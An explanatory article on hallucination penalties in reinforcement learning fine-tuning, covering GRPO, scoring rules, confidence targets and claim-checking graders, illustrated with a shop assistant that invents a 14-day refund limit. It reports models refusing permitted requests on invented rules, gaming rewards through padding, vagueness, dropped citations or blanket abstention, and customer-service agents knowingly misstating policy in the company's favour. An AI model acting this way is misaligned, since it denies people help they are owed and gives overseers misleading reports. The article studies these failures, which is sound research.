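# Hallucination penalties in reinforcement learning fine-tuning: unsupported claims, invented rules and over-refusal

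## What a hallucination penalty is, and what counts as an invented rule

A large language model writes text by predicting likely continuations, and some of what it writes is false or unsupported by its sources. Researchers call this hallucination. One way to reduce it is to train the model with a hallucination penalty, which is any part of a training reward that lowers the reward for an answer containing false or unsupported claims. The penalty may subtract a little for each such claim, or withhold the whole reward if the answer contains even one.

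Some of these claims are about rules. Suppose a customer asks an online shop for a refund on a kettle that stopped working after three weeks. The shop's support assistant is a language model with the company's refund policy in its prompt. The policy grants refunds on faulty goods with a receipt and sets no deadline, but the assistant refuses, saying the shop only gives refunds within 14 days of purchase. The customer has little reason to doubt this invented rule, since plenty of shops do have a 14-day limit. Deployed assistants have made mistakes of this kind.

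### How the penalty reaches the model

Reinforcement learning fine-tuning takes a model that can already follow instructions and adjusts it using grades for its answers. For each prompt, the training software samples several answers from the model. A grader, which may be an ordinary program or another language model, gives each answer a numerical score. The software then shifts the model's weights slightly to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so, and repeats the process with fresh samples. The model doesn't need to be shown a correct answer, because training changes how likely it is to repeat things it already produces.

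A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics problems. Its predecessor, PPO, needs a second network, about as large as the model itself, to estimate how well an answer ought to score. GRPO drops that network and compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt. If a group of G answers earns the rewards r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of answer i is

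A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

*Closing the Loop* (2026), a proposal for training legal models, points out that the advantage is a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which an answer's reward is above or below its group's average. A positive advantage raises the probability of the answer and a negative one lowers it.

Suppose a model samples four replies to the kettle customer. One grants the refund and cites the right clause. One apologises, says it cannot help and gives a phone number. Two cite the invented 14-day rule. If the grader gives 1 to any reply free of unsupported claims and 0 to the rest, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training then makes the invented rule less likely, as intended, but it also reinforces the useless apology as strongly as the correct reply. The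 formula does not distinguish a model that has learned to cite real rules from one that has learned to say less, so the rest of the reward has to do so, including through how it scores a non-answer.

If every reply in the group gets the same score, every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the group then contributes nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. So a model that cites the 14-day rule in every sample learns nothing from a pass-or-fail penalty on that prompt. The penalty works on errors the model makes only some of the time, and may not correct its most consistent inventions.

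Most versions of GRPO add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. The software keeps a frozen copy of an earlier version of the model, called the reference model, and penalises the new model more as its output probabilities drift further from the copy's. This is usually meant to stop the model from over-optimising against an imperfect grader. *DeepSeekMath* gave the penalty a weight of 0.04, while *Empowering RepoQA-Agent based on Reinforcement Learning Driven by Monte-carlo Tree Search* (2025) removed it to let the model explore more. The KL penalty doesn't measure whether an answer is true, so if the reference model often produces 14-day limits, the penalty pulls the new model back towards producing them too.

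### Unsupported by what?

A grader needs something to check claims against. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts a text supplied to the model or adds something the text does not support. An extrinsic hallucination is a claim that no supplied text can settle and that fails a check against world knowledge. The kettle refusal is intrinsic because the written policy is in the prompt. If the assistant had said that national consumer law caps refunds at 14 days, the error would be extrinsic.

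Definitions of hallucination vary, which matters when comparing published rates. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a hallucination benchmark, measures extrinsic hallucination against the model's training data and treats disagreement with real-world facts as a separate problem, "factuality". Under this definition, a false answer that matches the training data is not a hallucination. The definition is reasonable for studying why models make errors, but it suits rules badly because laws and company policies change. A model that accurately recites a repealed section of a statute has still given its reader the wrong law.

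A refund policy that mentions no deadline does not strictly contradict one. The 14-day limit counts as unsupported only because readers assume the written policy lists every ground for refusing a refund. That assumption is fair for a shop's policy but less safe for a statute, whose exceptions may be found in court decisions.

### Five ways to get a rule wrong

A penalty aimed at outright invented rules can miss other failures. Small changes to the kettle case produce each of them.

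| Failure | The kettle refund |
|---|---|
| The rule does not exist | The policy sets no deadline, and the assistant cites a 14-day limit |
| The rule exists, but the assistant misquotes it | The policy sets a 30-day limit, and the assistant gives it as 14 |
| The rule is real but does not support the claim | The assistant refuses and cites the clause on delivery charges |
| The assistant misapplies the rule | The policy has a 14-day limit for software downloads, and the assistant applies it to a kettle |
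| The assistant applies a rule without stating it | The assistant closes the request on day 21 and gives no reason |

The distinction between a non-existent rule and a misquoted one is unclear in practice. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested commercial legal research tools that retrieve documents before they answer. Westlaw's assistant generated a statement that a paragraph of Rule 4007 of the US Federal Rules of Bankruptcy Procedure makes certain deadlines "jurisdictional". Rule 4007 exists but has no such paragraph, so a grader that looked up only the rule's number would have accepted the claim.

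The same Stanford group calls an answer "misgrounded" if it states the law correctly but misreads the source it cites or cites one that does not apply. Their example is the true statement that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning. Magesh and colleagues count this as a hallucination although the statement is true and the case is real. They call an answer with no citation "ungrounded" and treat it as merely incomplete, since it asserts nothing false. They apply these labels only to correct answers, so the refusal that cites the delivery clause would count as incorrect in their scheme. Requiring the source to support the claim makes sense because, if a citation only had to exist, a tool that attached *Brown v. Board of Education* to every answer would be free of hallucinations. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024),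 a summary of the same study, argues that misgrounded citations may do more harm than invented cases because they look authoritative. They are also harder to detect, since someone has to read the source, whereas a search is enough to expose an invented case.

Misapplication is even harder to catch, because the rule's name, number and wording can all be right even though the rule doesn't fit the facts. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for legal agents, sorts errors into 27 kinds and separates fabricated sources from real sources wrongly applied. It also has categories for distorting a rule's conditions, ignoring its exceptions and quoting it out of context. Citing a rule that is no longer in force is a similar error. In the Stanford tests, Lexis+ AI recited a real Missouri law against camping on state land and supported it with a real case, *Byrd v. State*, which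 had struck the law down.

A model can also act on an invented rule. *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026) describes an agent told to scrap circuit boards that had condensation damage. The agent decided that water-damaged boards must be kept in a fridge. It searched the company's records for a "fridge" location, found nothing, and concluded that someone had already thrown the boards away, although they were in the warehouse with everything else.

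In a cleaner laboratory case, *Phantom Guardrails* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), language models saw the logs of a simple board game in which every move was legal and were asked which filters the playing program needed. The models switched on a filter against "special-rule" violations, though the game had no such rule, in 15 of 60 runs when the logs contained a harmless repeated square and in none of 60 when they didn't. Eleven of the 15 came from one model, GLM-5.1, so the rate is weak evidence about models in general. Both the fridge agent and these models wrote down their reasons, which a grader can check. When a model acts without giving a reason, the grader has to work out whether the real rules allowed the action.

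### Where a rule can live

Whether anyone can look up a rule depends on where its text is. This is easiest when the text is in the prompt, as the shop's written policy is, because a grader can receive the same document and compare it with the assistant's reply. How accurately graders do this has to be measured. The model may also fail to use a rule it has been given. In the same business tests that produced the imaginary fridge, an agent arranging a holiday ignored an explicit rule that days off should be consecutive.

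Rules can also be recorded in a public database, as statutes and court decisions are. *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes a grader that looks up each statute the model cites. It extracts the statute's name, number and content, measures how similar the content is to real statutes, and then compares the citation with the matching statute under fixed rules. The reward is the share of citations that pass. This catches rules that do not exist and many misquotations, but it also passes genuine statutes that have no bearing on the case. Because the reward is a share, a model can raise it by adding such statutes. For example, an answer with one genuine and one fake citation scores 0.5, but would score 0.9 with eight more genuine but irrelevant citations.

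A lookup like this also needs a citation to check. Magesh and colleagues found that Westlaw's assistant stated propositions from overruled cases without citing the cases, and suspected that the product was suppressing citations its own database had flagged as bad law. They called this dangerous because it hides the claims most likely to be false. A model penalized for bad citations could likewise keep the claim and drop the reference.

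A rule can also come from a third place, the model's training, without appearing in the prompt or any public source. Many safety rules are at least partly of this sort. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the behaviour the company trains its models towards, but it also refers to more detailed policies and warns that the public version "may not include every detail". OpenAI can also insert system messages that outside developers may not see. So when a model declines a request because "my guidelines prohibit this", OpenAI may be able to check the claim against its own documents, but an outside grader cannot. If a tendency to refuse came from human ratings of example answers, the rule may not be written down anywhere.

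A model's description of its own guidelines is unreliable and needs a source like any other claim. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, prompted four models from 2024 and 2025 to describe their safety rules in 45 categories of harm, then tested whether their behaviour matched. It matched the stated rule 80% of the time for o4-mini and about 25% of the time for Llama-3.3-70B, whose stated rules called for refusal without exception in 36 of the categories. However, o4-mini gave no testable rule for 13 categories.

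### Over-abstention and over-refusal

A model that avoids unsupported claims by answering less can fail in two ways. Over-abstention is declining a question the model would have answered correctly, and over-refusal is declining a request that the governing rules allow. The standard example of over-refusal, which *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) repeats, is a model that will not explain how to kill someone in the video game *Call of Duty*. The two failures are easy to confuse because both end in "I can't help with that". *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, separates three reasons a model might decline: the question may have no answer, the model may not know the answer, or answering may be harmful or otherwise improper.

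If a hallucination rate counts only the questions a model attempts, a low rate can hide a great deal of over-abstention. Bang and colleagues used this definition when they tested models on short questions drawn from Wikipedia. Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o had similar hallucination rates, 48% and 45%, but Llama declined 83% of the questions and GPT-4o declined 4%. Llama answered 9% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. The benchmark treats all these refusals as mistaken because it assumes the models saw Wikipedia in training. That is probably too harsh on a small model, which may well have been right that it did not know the answers.

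Paired tests avoid some of this trouble. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentAbstain*, built 263 pairs of tasks that differ in one detail, so that an agent should act in one version and hold back in the other. An agent that always refuses or always acts gets every pair wrong. The best of the 17 models they tested got both halves right in 59.5% of pairs.

An invented rule can itself cause an over-refusal. In the kettle case, the assistant knows everything it needs to know and the policy allows the refund, but the assistant refuses because of a deadline it made up. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reproduces this situation with customer-service agents. Each agent first had to show, by answering a neutral question, that it knew what the customer was owed under the written policy. Without a business incentive, agents made false claims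 in at most 2.1% of conversations. When their instructions favoured the company's preferred outcome, without telling them to lie, the average across 18 models rose to about a quarter, with several models near zero and one above 50%. False statements of policy were the most common tactic in five of the eight kinds of service tested, when runs in which agents were told to lie are also counted. In one illustration, an agent denies a card refund by making up a policy about opened packages.

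An invented rule does not always lead to over-refusal. The useless filter in the board-game study blocked no legal move, so Wang and colleagues say it was not over-refusal. Removing an invented rule does not always remove the refusal either. A penalty on the sentence about 14 days discourages the assistant from writing it, but the assistant can avoid the sentence by granting the refund or by refusing it without an explanation. A grader that checks only the claims in the reply would give both replies the same score.

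## Theory: what different scoring rules reward

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with any chance of guessing right scores better on average by guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is why hallucination survives the later stages of training, even though developers use those stages partly to remove it. They compare the models to students taking an exam that doesn't deduct marks for wrong answers.

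Suppose a question has a finite list of plausible answers and the model is unsure which the grader will accept. At least one is right, so at least one has a chance above zero of being accepted. Giving that answer has a positive expected score, while abstaining scores zero.

Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined graded this way. The tenth, WildBench, rates chat replies out of ten, and under its instructions "I don't know" could score lower than a decent answer containing a hallucination. Developers choose models and training methods partly by such scores. Many also use the right-or-wrong grade as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the incentive acts on the model directly.

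*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but if the scoring rule subtracted a point for each wrong answer, it would score about −56 per hundred questions and GPT-5-mini about −5.

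### The confidence threshold

The 2025 paper proposes penalizing mistakes and stating the penalty in the question. Each question includes an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, along with the scoring: a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points, and "I don't know" earns 0. The paper calls t a confidence target.

The general case allows some credit for abstaining. Let a right answer earn 1, an abstention a, and a wrong answer −λ. A model with probability p of being right expects p − λ(1 − p) from answering. That is more than a when

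p > (a + λ) / (1 + λ)

| Right | Abstain | Wrong | Answering pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −3 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0 | −9 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 0.67 |

The 2025 paper mistakenly gives the penalty for a 0.75 target as 2; the formula and the 2026 version both give 3. For the last row, all three rewards need to be halved first, so that a and λ are both one half. The two bottom rows both give some credit for abstaining, but they reward very different behaviour. The first discourages only wild guesses, while under the second, an assistant that is 60% sure of a refund deadline should not state it.

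A penalty for errors and a credit for abstaining are interchangeable. Kalai and colleagues show that a penalty of L sets the same confidence threshold for answering as a credit of L/(1 + L) with no penalty, and they prefer the credit because people find it easier to understand. In GRPO, the two schemes produce identical advantages because the advantage formula cancels any shift or rescaling of the scores.

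The 2026 paper also tests whether stating the scoring rule changes which methods look good. The researchers added a simple safeguard to four leading models, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary accuracy scoring, the safeguard lowered every model's score, for example from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro. When the question stated a penalty of 1, the safeguard raised every score. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without it, so they would have done better by never answering. This is good evidence about how to design a test, but the researchers did not train any models, and training may not produce the threshold that makes sense for a rational test-taker.

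### When the size of the penalty stops mattering

GRPO can erase the penalty altogether. Take a group of G replies to a question the model cannot answer, with k wrong answers, G − k abstentions and no right answer. The rewards take only two values, −λ and a, and their standard deviation is proportional to the gap between them, a + λ. Dividing by it leaves

- advantage of a wrong answer: −√((G − k)/k)
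- advantage of an abstention: +√(k/(G − k))

The advantages do not depend on λ or a. If two of the eight answers in a group are wrong, those two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, whether the penalty for a mistake is 0.1 points or 90. Raising the penalty therefore has no effect on such questions.

The penalty does matter in a group that also contains a right answer, but its effect is easy to misjudge. Here are the advantages for eight replies, of which one is right, three are wrong and four are abstentions:

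| Penalty | Right answer | Abstention | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| 9 | +0.95 | +0.73 | −1.29 |

Making the penalty for mistakes nine times as large mostly shrinks a right answer's lead over an abstention, from 1.51 to 0.22. It hardly changes how strongly training discourages wrong answers.

Credit for abstaining has a similar side effect. *TIAR* (2026) analyzes a scheme that gives more credit for abstaining on harder questions. The extra credit raises the group's average reward, so the reward for a rare right answer exceeds that average by less. In a trial, accuracy was 0.76% lower than with a fixed three-valued reward, while a measure of abstention quality was only 0.15% higher.

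Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, examine the cancellation when the model already abstains nearly all the time. A group of G responses then contains at most one answer, whose advantage is +√(G − 1) if it is right and −√(G − 1) if it is wrong, whatever the penalty. These balance when the answer is right half the time, so the threshold for answering moves to 0.5. With a penalty of 4.5, the intended threshold is 0.82, so GRPO would train the model to answer questions on which it is only 50% to 82% reliable. By the same algebra, the 1, 0.1, 0 scheme, whose threshold of 0.1 encourages answering, would also move to 0.5 and make the model abstain too often. Variants of GRPO that don't divide by the standard deviation keep the intended threshold.

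### What keeps a model answering

A grader that gives the useless apology full marks, as in the kettle example, sets a = 1 and λ = 0 in the threshold formula, so the threshold is 1. Answering then never earns a higher expected reward than abstaining, and it earns a lower one if there is any risk of error.

The KL penalty is then the only thing that keeps the model talking. If β is the weight of that penalty, the best trade-off between reward and staying close to the reference model gives each reply y the probability

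π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

where π_ref(y) is its probability under the reference model and r(y) its reward. Compared with replies that score 0, replies that score 1 become more likely by a factor of e^(1/β). At a weight of 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, that factor is about 72 billion. Wrong answers all but disappear, and the remaining replies keep their old proportions. So if the reference model is right 40% of the time, wrong 55% and abstains 5%, the optimum is right 40/45 of the time, or about 89%, and abstains about 11%. It is very nearly the reference model conditioned on making no error.

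Such a good result is unlikely on new questions. The formula describes a single training prompt, for which the grader's scores have in effect identified which of the model's answers is right. On a new question, the model has no such scores and must rely on whatever general habit it learned. Declining when unsure is probably easier to learn than thousands of separate facts.

Training may not reach the optimum either. Che and colleagues prove that the KL penalty's gradient shrinks as a model stops answering. If P is the probability of answering, the gradients of the reward and the penalty both contain a factor of P(1 − P), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers one time in a thousand. The penalty's gradient also grows with distance from the reference model, but much too slowly to compensate. As the model stops answering hard questions, it also answers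 fewer easy ones, because it uses the same mechanism to decide whether to answer both.

They tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, with trivia questions chosen so that answering everything would lose points on average. The model had to start each reply with either an "answer" token or a "refuse" token. On 500 held-out questions that it could answer, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In a control run, they removed the reward signal from the hard questions only, and the median stayed at 1.000. A 7B model stopped answering just as fast in a single run, refused almost every question for about 6,000 steps and then recovered.

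A developer watching the reward curve could mistake all of this for progress, because the average reward rises towards zero as the model stops losing points.

The experiment is artificial in that real refusals are sentences and the researchers built the question mix to produce the collapse. They think TruthRL, a method that rewards "I don't know", avoided the collapse because answering its training questions probably did not score worse on average than abstaining. Their proof covers rewards of 1, 0 and −λ, so it does not strictly apply to a grader that gives abstentions full marks. But the fading comes from the KL term, and the pressure to abstain is stronger under such a grader.

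### Length, padding and vagueness

So far each reply has been a single answer, right or wrong. Longer replies make several claims, and the way the grader combines them into one score creates further incentives.

Under a whole-response reward, a reply fails if any claim in it is wrong, so adding a claim can never raise its chance of passing. If each claim is 95% reliable and errors are independent, a reply with 5 claims passes 77% of the time and one with 20 claims passes 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Errors in real answers tend to cluster, so long replies pass somewhat more often than they would if errors were independent. Binary retrieval-augmented reward, a method with published training results, uses this all-or-nothing scoring.

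A reward that adds up the scores of individual claims encourages the model to pad its answers with trivia that is likely to be supported. If a supported claim scores +1 and an unsupported one scores −1, a claim with a 95% chance of being supported earns 0.9 points on average. Twenty such claims earn an average of 18 points, while five earn 4.5.

Averaging removes the bonus for length but lets a model dilute its errors with padding, as with the statute lookup described earlier. Even repeated citations work as padding. A reply with two real citations and two invented ones scores 2/4 = 0.5, and repeating one of the real citations eight more times raises the score to 10/12 = 0.83. A grader can discard duplicates, but the model can still pad with irrelevant statutes. Subtracting a fixed amount for each invented citation closes this loophole because padding doesn't reduce the penalty, but a model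 can then avoid the penalty by citing nothing.

Nearly all of these rules reward vagueness. Suppose "refunds close after 14 days" has an 80% chance of passing the grader and "time limits may apply" has a 99% chance. With a reward of 1 for a claim that passes and a penalty of 3 for one that fails, the specific sentence scores 0.2 on average and the vague one scores 0.96, even though the customer learns almost nothing from the vague one.

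The kettle refund shows the main ways in which a model can raise its reward:

| What the model does | In the kettle case | Where this raises the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Knows or reads more | The assistant finds the refund clause and quotes it correctly | Any rule with an accurate grader that scores claims |
| Says less | The assistant apologises and gives a phone number | Whole-response rewards, and generous credit for abstaining |
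| Pads | The assistant adds six true sentences about delivery | Summed and averaged rewards |
| Turns vague | The assistant says that time limits may apply | Any rule whose grader passes claims too loose to check |
| Applies a rule without stating it | The assistant closes the request on day 21 and gives no reason | Any rule that scores only what the reply says |

A weak grader adds to the incentive to guess. Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as judges sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

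### Rewarding stated confidence

Kalai and colleagues proposed confidence targets for tests. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, used them as a reward to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, with a random confidence threshold stated in each prompt. The trained model abstained about as often whatever the threshold. It declined problems even at a threshold of zero, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, and often did worse there than a model trained with an ordinary right-or-wrong reward.

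Their alternative takes the decision to abstain away from the model. The model answers every question and states a confidence c between 0 and 1, and software withholds the answer if c is below the user's threshold t. For a given t, the score is 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 2t − 1 for a withheld one, which by the earlier formula makes t the break-even point. The training reward is the average of this score over all thresholds from 0 to 1:

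R = 2c − c² if the answer is right, and −c² if it is wrong

A model that states confidence c and has a true chance q of being right earns an average reward of 2cq − c², which is highest at c = q. If q is 60%, the model averages 0.36 by stating 60% confidence, 0.20 by stating 100% and 0 by stating 0%. Statisticians call a reward that is highest for an honest report a strictly proper scoring rule. This one is a version of the Brier score, a standard measure of probability forecasts.

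Under the formula from Wu and colleagues, an honest model with probability q of answering correctly receives q² on average, so it still gains by knowing more. Rewarding honesty alone does not guarantee that gain. Che and colleagues point out that a plain Brier score gives an honest model 1 − q(1 − q) on average, which is 0.79 when q is 0.3 and 1 when q is 0. A model could then gain by getting hard questions wrong on purpose and admitting it. They recommend adding a reward for correctness with a weight above 1. Wu and colleagues' formula amounts to a weight of exactly 1, the borderline case. At that weight, getting worse never raises the average reward, but the incentive to improve fades on questions the model almost always gets wrong.

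The results are encouraging, though narrower than the headline comparison with larger models suggests. On BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard mathematics problems, the small model's calibration error (roughly, the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy) was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after ordinary training, and its accuracy did not fall. Wu and colleagues also measured how much the ratio of right to wrong answers improves when a model may withhold some. On a log scale, the small model gained about 0.80 and GPT-5 gained 0.21. This compares how well each model sorts its own right answers from its wrong ones. GPT-5 still solved more of the problems, 68% against about 40%.

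The critic, the second network that PPO trains to predict the score, gave an even better signal on BeyondAIME. Its calibration error was 0.06, without the model stating any confidence. The critic transferred poorly to SimpleQA, where the model trained to state its confidence did better. That model's error was 0.46, down from 0.82 before any training and level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, but still very poor.

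Wu and colleagues extended the method to individual claims within an answer. The training data showed only whether the final answer was right, so they first multiplied the confidences of the steps to get one confidence for the whole answer. Ten steps at 80% each give 11%, which is sensible for a wrong answer, but each step still has a fairly high confidence. Using the lowest step confidence instead trained the model to single out its weakest step, and it worked better at the level of claims.

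This approach could suit answers about rules. For example, an assistant could quote the refund clause with confidence and flag the 14-day limit as doubtful. But Kalai and colleagues warn that some users ignore low-confidence warnings, in which case it may be better to withhold the claim.

Che and colleagues tested a similar reward, with a correctness weight of 2, on the question mix that had led their small model to stop answering. The share of questions the model would answer once deployed rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. They used a small trained readout to get the model's confidence from its internal state, so it is still unknown whether the model could state that confidence in words.

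### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the idea that better scoring can fix hallucination. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, continues text according to statistical patterns. They argue that it has no representation of what it knows, so it cannot learn from a reward for admitting ignorance. As evidence, they tested a separate program that checks each claim against a structured database and forces the model to abstain when the check fails. They report that this stopped all false answers in their tests, and that changing the incentives did not.

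Part of this objection is hard to defend. "I don't know" is also a continuation of text, and a model can learn when to produce it. Models also have some usable information about their own reliability. After the training by Wu and colleagues, a right answer received higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time on BeyondAIME and 70% of the time on SimpleQA, where chance would give 50%. The success of an external checker doesn't show that training is useless. The objection still partly holds for rules, because a model can't tell from memory that a legislature repealed a statute last month and would have to look it up.

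A more mathematical objection is that hallucination is unavoidable. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, prove that for any list of models a computer could enumerate, there is a true function that every model on the list gets wrong on some input. They also show that any model predicting whether computer programs will halt must make infinitely many mistakes. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, replies that hallucinations are avoidable because models can abstain. This answers the theorems as stated, because the halting proof allows the model only "yes" or "no", and the general proof counts any output other than the true one as a hallucination, including "I don't know". The theorems do rule out a model that answers everything correctly. Kalai and colleagues give a trivial counterexample to the claim that hallucination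 is unavoidable, a program with a fixed list of answers and a calculator that says "I don't know" to everything else. Nobody would want to use that program, so the practical question is how much a model has to decline.

Scoring incentives explain why later training fails to replace errors with abstentions, but a separate theory explains where the errors come from. The same papers argue that a model learning to predict text will get arbitrary facts wrong if it has seen them too rarely. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the newly trained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This theory doesn't easily explain why models invent references to books and articles, which usually appear many times in the data. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. The same may be true of case names and section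 numbers, in which case giving the model a database would reduce these errors more than adjusting the penalty would.

All of these arguments assume that a model hallucinates when it doesn't know the answer, but some invented rules don't fit that assumption. The customer-service agents described earlier showed that they knew what the customer was owed, then misstated the policy in the company's favour. A confidence threshold would not have stopped them, because they were not guessing. A penalty for false statements of policy might prevent this behaviour if it outweighs whatever the agent gains by refusing and the grader has the policy to check against.

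## Training experiments: penalising false claims in long answers

A program can easily grade a short answer by comparing it with the correct one. A long answer, such as a biography or an explanation of a refund policy, may contain dozens of claims and has no single correct text to compare it with. Researchers have therefore trained models with graders that look up evidence for each answer's claims. This reliably lowers the share of false claims, but it also tends to shorten answers, and the number of true claims lost along with the false ones varies between experiments.

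### How a grader checks a long answer

Most of these graders copy tools that researchers built for testing models, such as FActScore and VeriScore. They work in four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact and make sense on their own. "She was born in Leeds and studied law there" becomes two claims, with the woman's name in place of "she".
2. A search engine, or an index of stored documents, finds passages related to each claim.
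3. A language model reads each claim next to its passages and decides whether they support it.
4. A program combines the verdicts into a reward, often the share of claims that have support.

Splitting an answer into separate claims can hide a misapplied rule. Suppose the shop's assistant writes, "Our policy has a 14-day limit for software downloads, so we can't refund your kettle." The claim about the policy is true, and a grader that checks it in isolation should accept it. The mistake is applying the software limit to a kettle, and the splitting may remove the word "so", which links the two.

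The pipeline is also slow. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore originally took about two minutes per answer. The team at Meta cut this to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but the grader needed 32 GPUs, as many as they used to update the model. In *Baichuan-M3*, a report on a medical model, Dou, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe storing earlier verdicts and reusing them for claims with similar meanings, which saved about 85% of the searches. They warn that this system may treat two claims as the same when they differ slightly in a drug's dosage. Presumably, it could also confuse a 14-day limit with a 30-day one.

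### A reward for contradicting nothing

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, grade each answer as a whole instead of splitting it into claims. Their grader, the language model Qwen3-32B, compares the answer with eight passages from web pages downloaded in advance. The reward is 0 if the grader finds a contradiction and 1 if it finds none. This method, which they call binary retrieval-augmented reward, runs two to four times faster than checking claims one by one.

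They used it to train two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-4B, with GRPO and a KL penalty, on prompts from real conversations with chatbots. For comparison, they trained the same models with a claim-level reward, the share of claims that VeriScore marked as supported. The hallucination rate in this table is the share of unsupported claims, averaged over biographies and a test about mostly obscure people, places and things. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's.

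| Model and reward | Hallucination rate | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 61.9% | 54.7 |
| Claim-level reward | 40.6% | 42.2 |
| Binary reward | 37.5% | 53.9 |
| Qwen3-4B before training | 66.2% | 41.7 |
| Claim-level reward | 46.9% | 38.4 |
| Binary reward | 37.7% | 43.0 |

For the larger model, the binary reward cut the hallucination rate by 39.3% in relative terms and lowered the AlpacaEval score by 1.4%, while the claim-level reward lowered that score by 22.8%. The model trained with the claim-level reward had drifted towards general statements that are hard to get wrong, as the theory predicts. The contrast is much weaker in the smaller model, where the claim-level reward lowered the score by about 8%.

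The evidence that the binary reward preserves skills is limited, because Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped training if the score on any of their ten skill benchmarks dropped by more than 10%. A serious loss of skill would have ended the run before it could grow. Their results show that at some point in training hallucination has fallen a lot and skill has not. That is useful to a developer who can run the same checks, but it doesn't show that longer training would be safe. Early stopping also didn't protect the claim-level model, which still ended 22.8% down after they halted its run at 1,000 steps, half the usual number.

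On biographies, the 8B model's average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6, but its correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6, so nearly all of the net reduction was in false claims.

The same reward also made the model decline short questions. On PopQA, a set of questions about people and things of varying fame, wrong answers fell from 71.2% of questions to 26.8%, while the model declined 55.2% and answered about 18% correctly. When the prompt demanded an answer, the model got 20.6% right, against 20.2% before training, so training had barely changed its knowledge. The reward gives "I don't know" full marks because it contradicts no document. Presumably only the KL penalty and early stopping kept the model from declining every question.

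This reward can fail to penalise invented rules, which is a serious gap. Under its instructions, the grader should give full marks to an answer that includes information missing from the documents, as long as nothing in the answer contradicts them. The shop assistant's invented 14-day limit could therefore earn a reward of 1.

### Requiring support for every claim

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Wang, Yang and colleagues at Peking University and Xiaomi trained Qwen3-4B and Xiaomi's MiMo-7B without a KL penalty. A long answer earned a reward of 1 only if the grader found support for every claim, and 0 otherwise. They instructed the grader to treat a claim as unsupported unless a clear excerpt backed it. Some training questions concerned a long document that the model could see. Others were open-ended trivia questions with documents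 that only the grader could see. The rest were short questions, including mathematics problems with no solution.

To discourage bare answers, the researchers subtracted up to 0.2 from the reward of an answer that gave no extra detail. This is a weak incentive, because adding detail increases the expected reward only if it raises the risk of an unsupported claim by less than 20 percentage points. In the earlier example, where each claim is 95% reliable, going from 5 claims to 20 lowers the chance of passing by 41 percentage points.

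The models' answers became much shorter. On FACTS Grounding, a test of answering from a supplied document, the share of Qwen3-4B's answers with no unsupported claims rose from 47% to 79%, but the average number of claims fell from 8.5 to 4.2. On biographies, the share of fully supported answers rose from 5% to 44%, but the test counts a refusal as fully correct, and the trained Qwen3 models refused about 30% of these questions. They answered perhaps only 14% of the questions with a biography free of unsupported claims.

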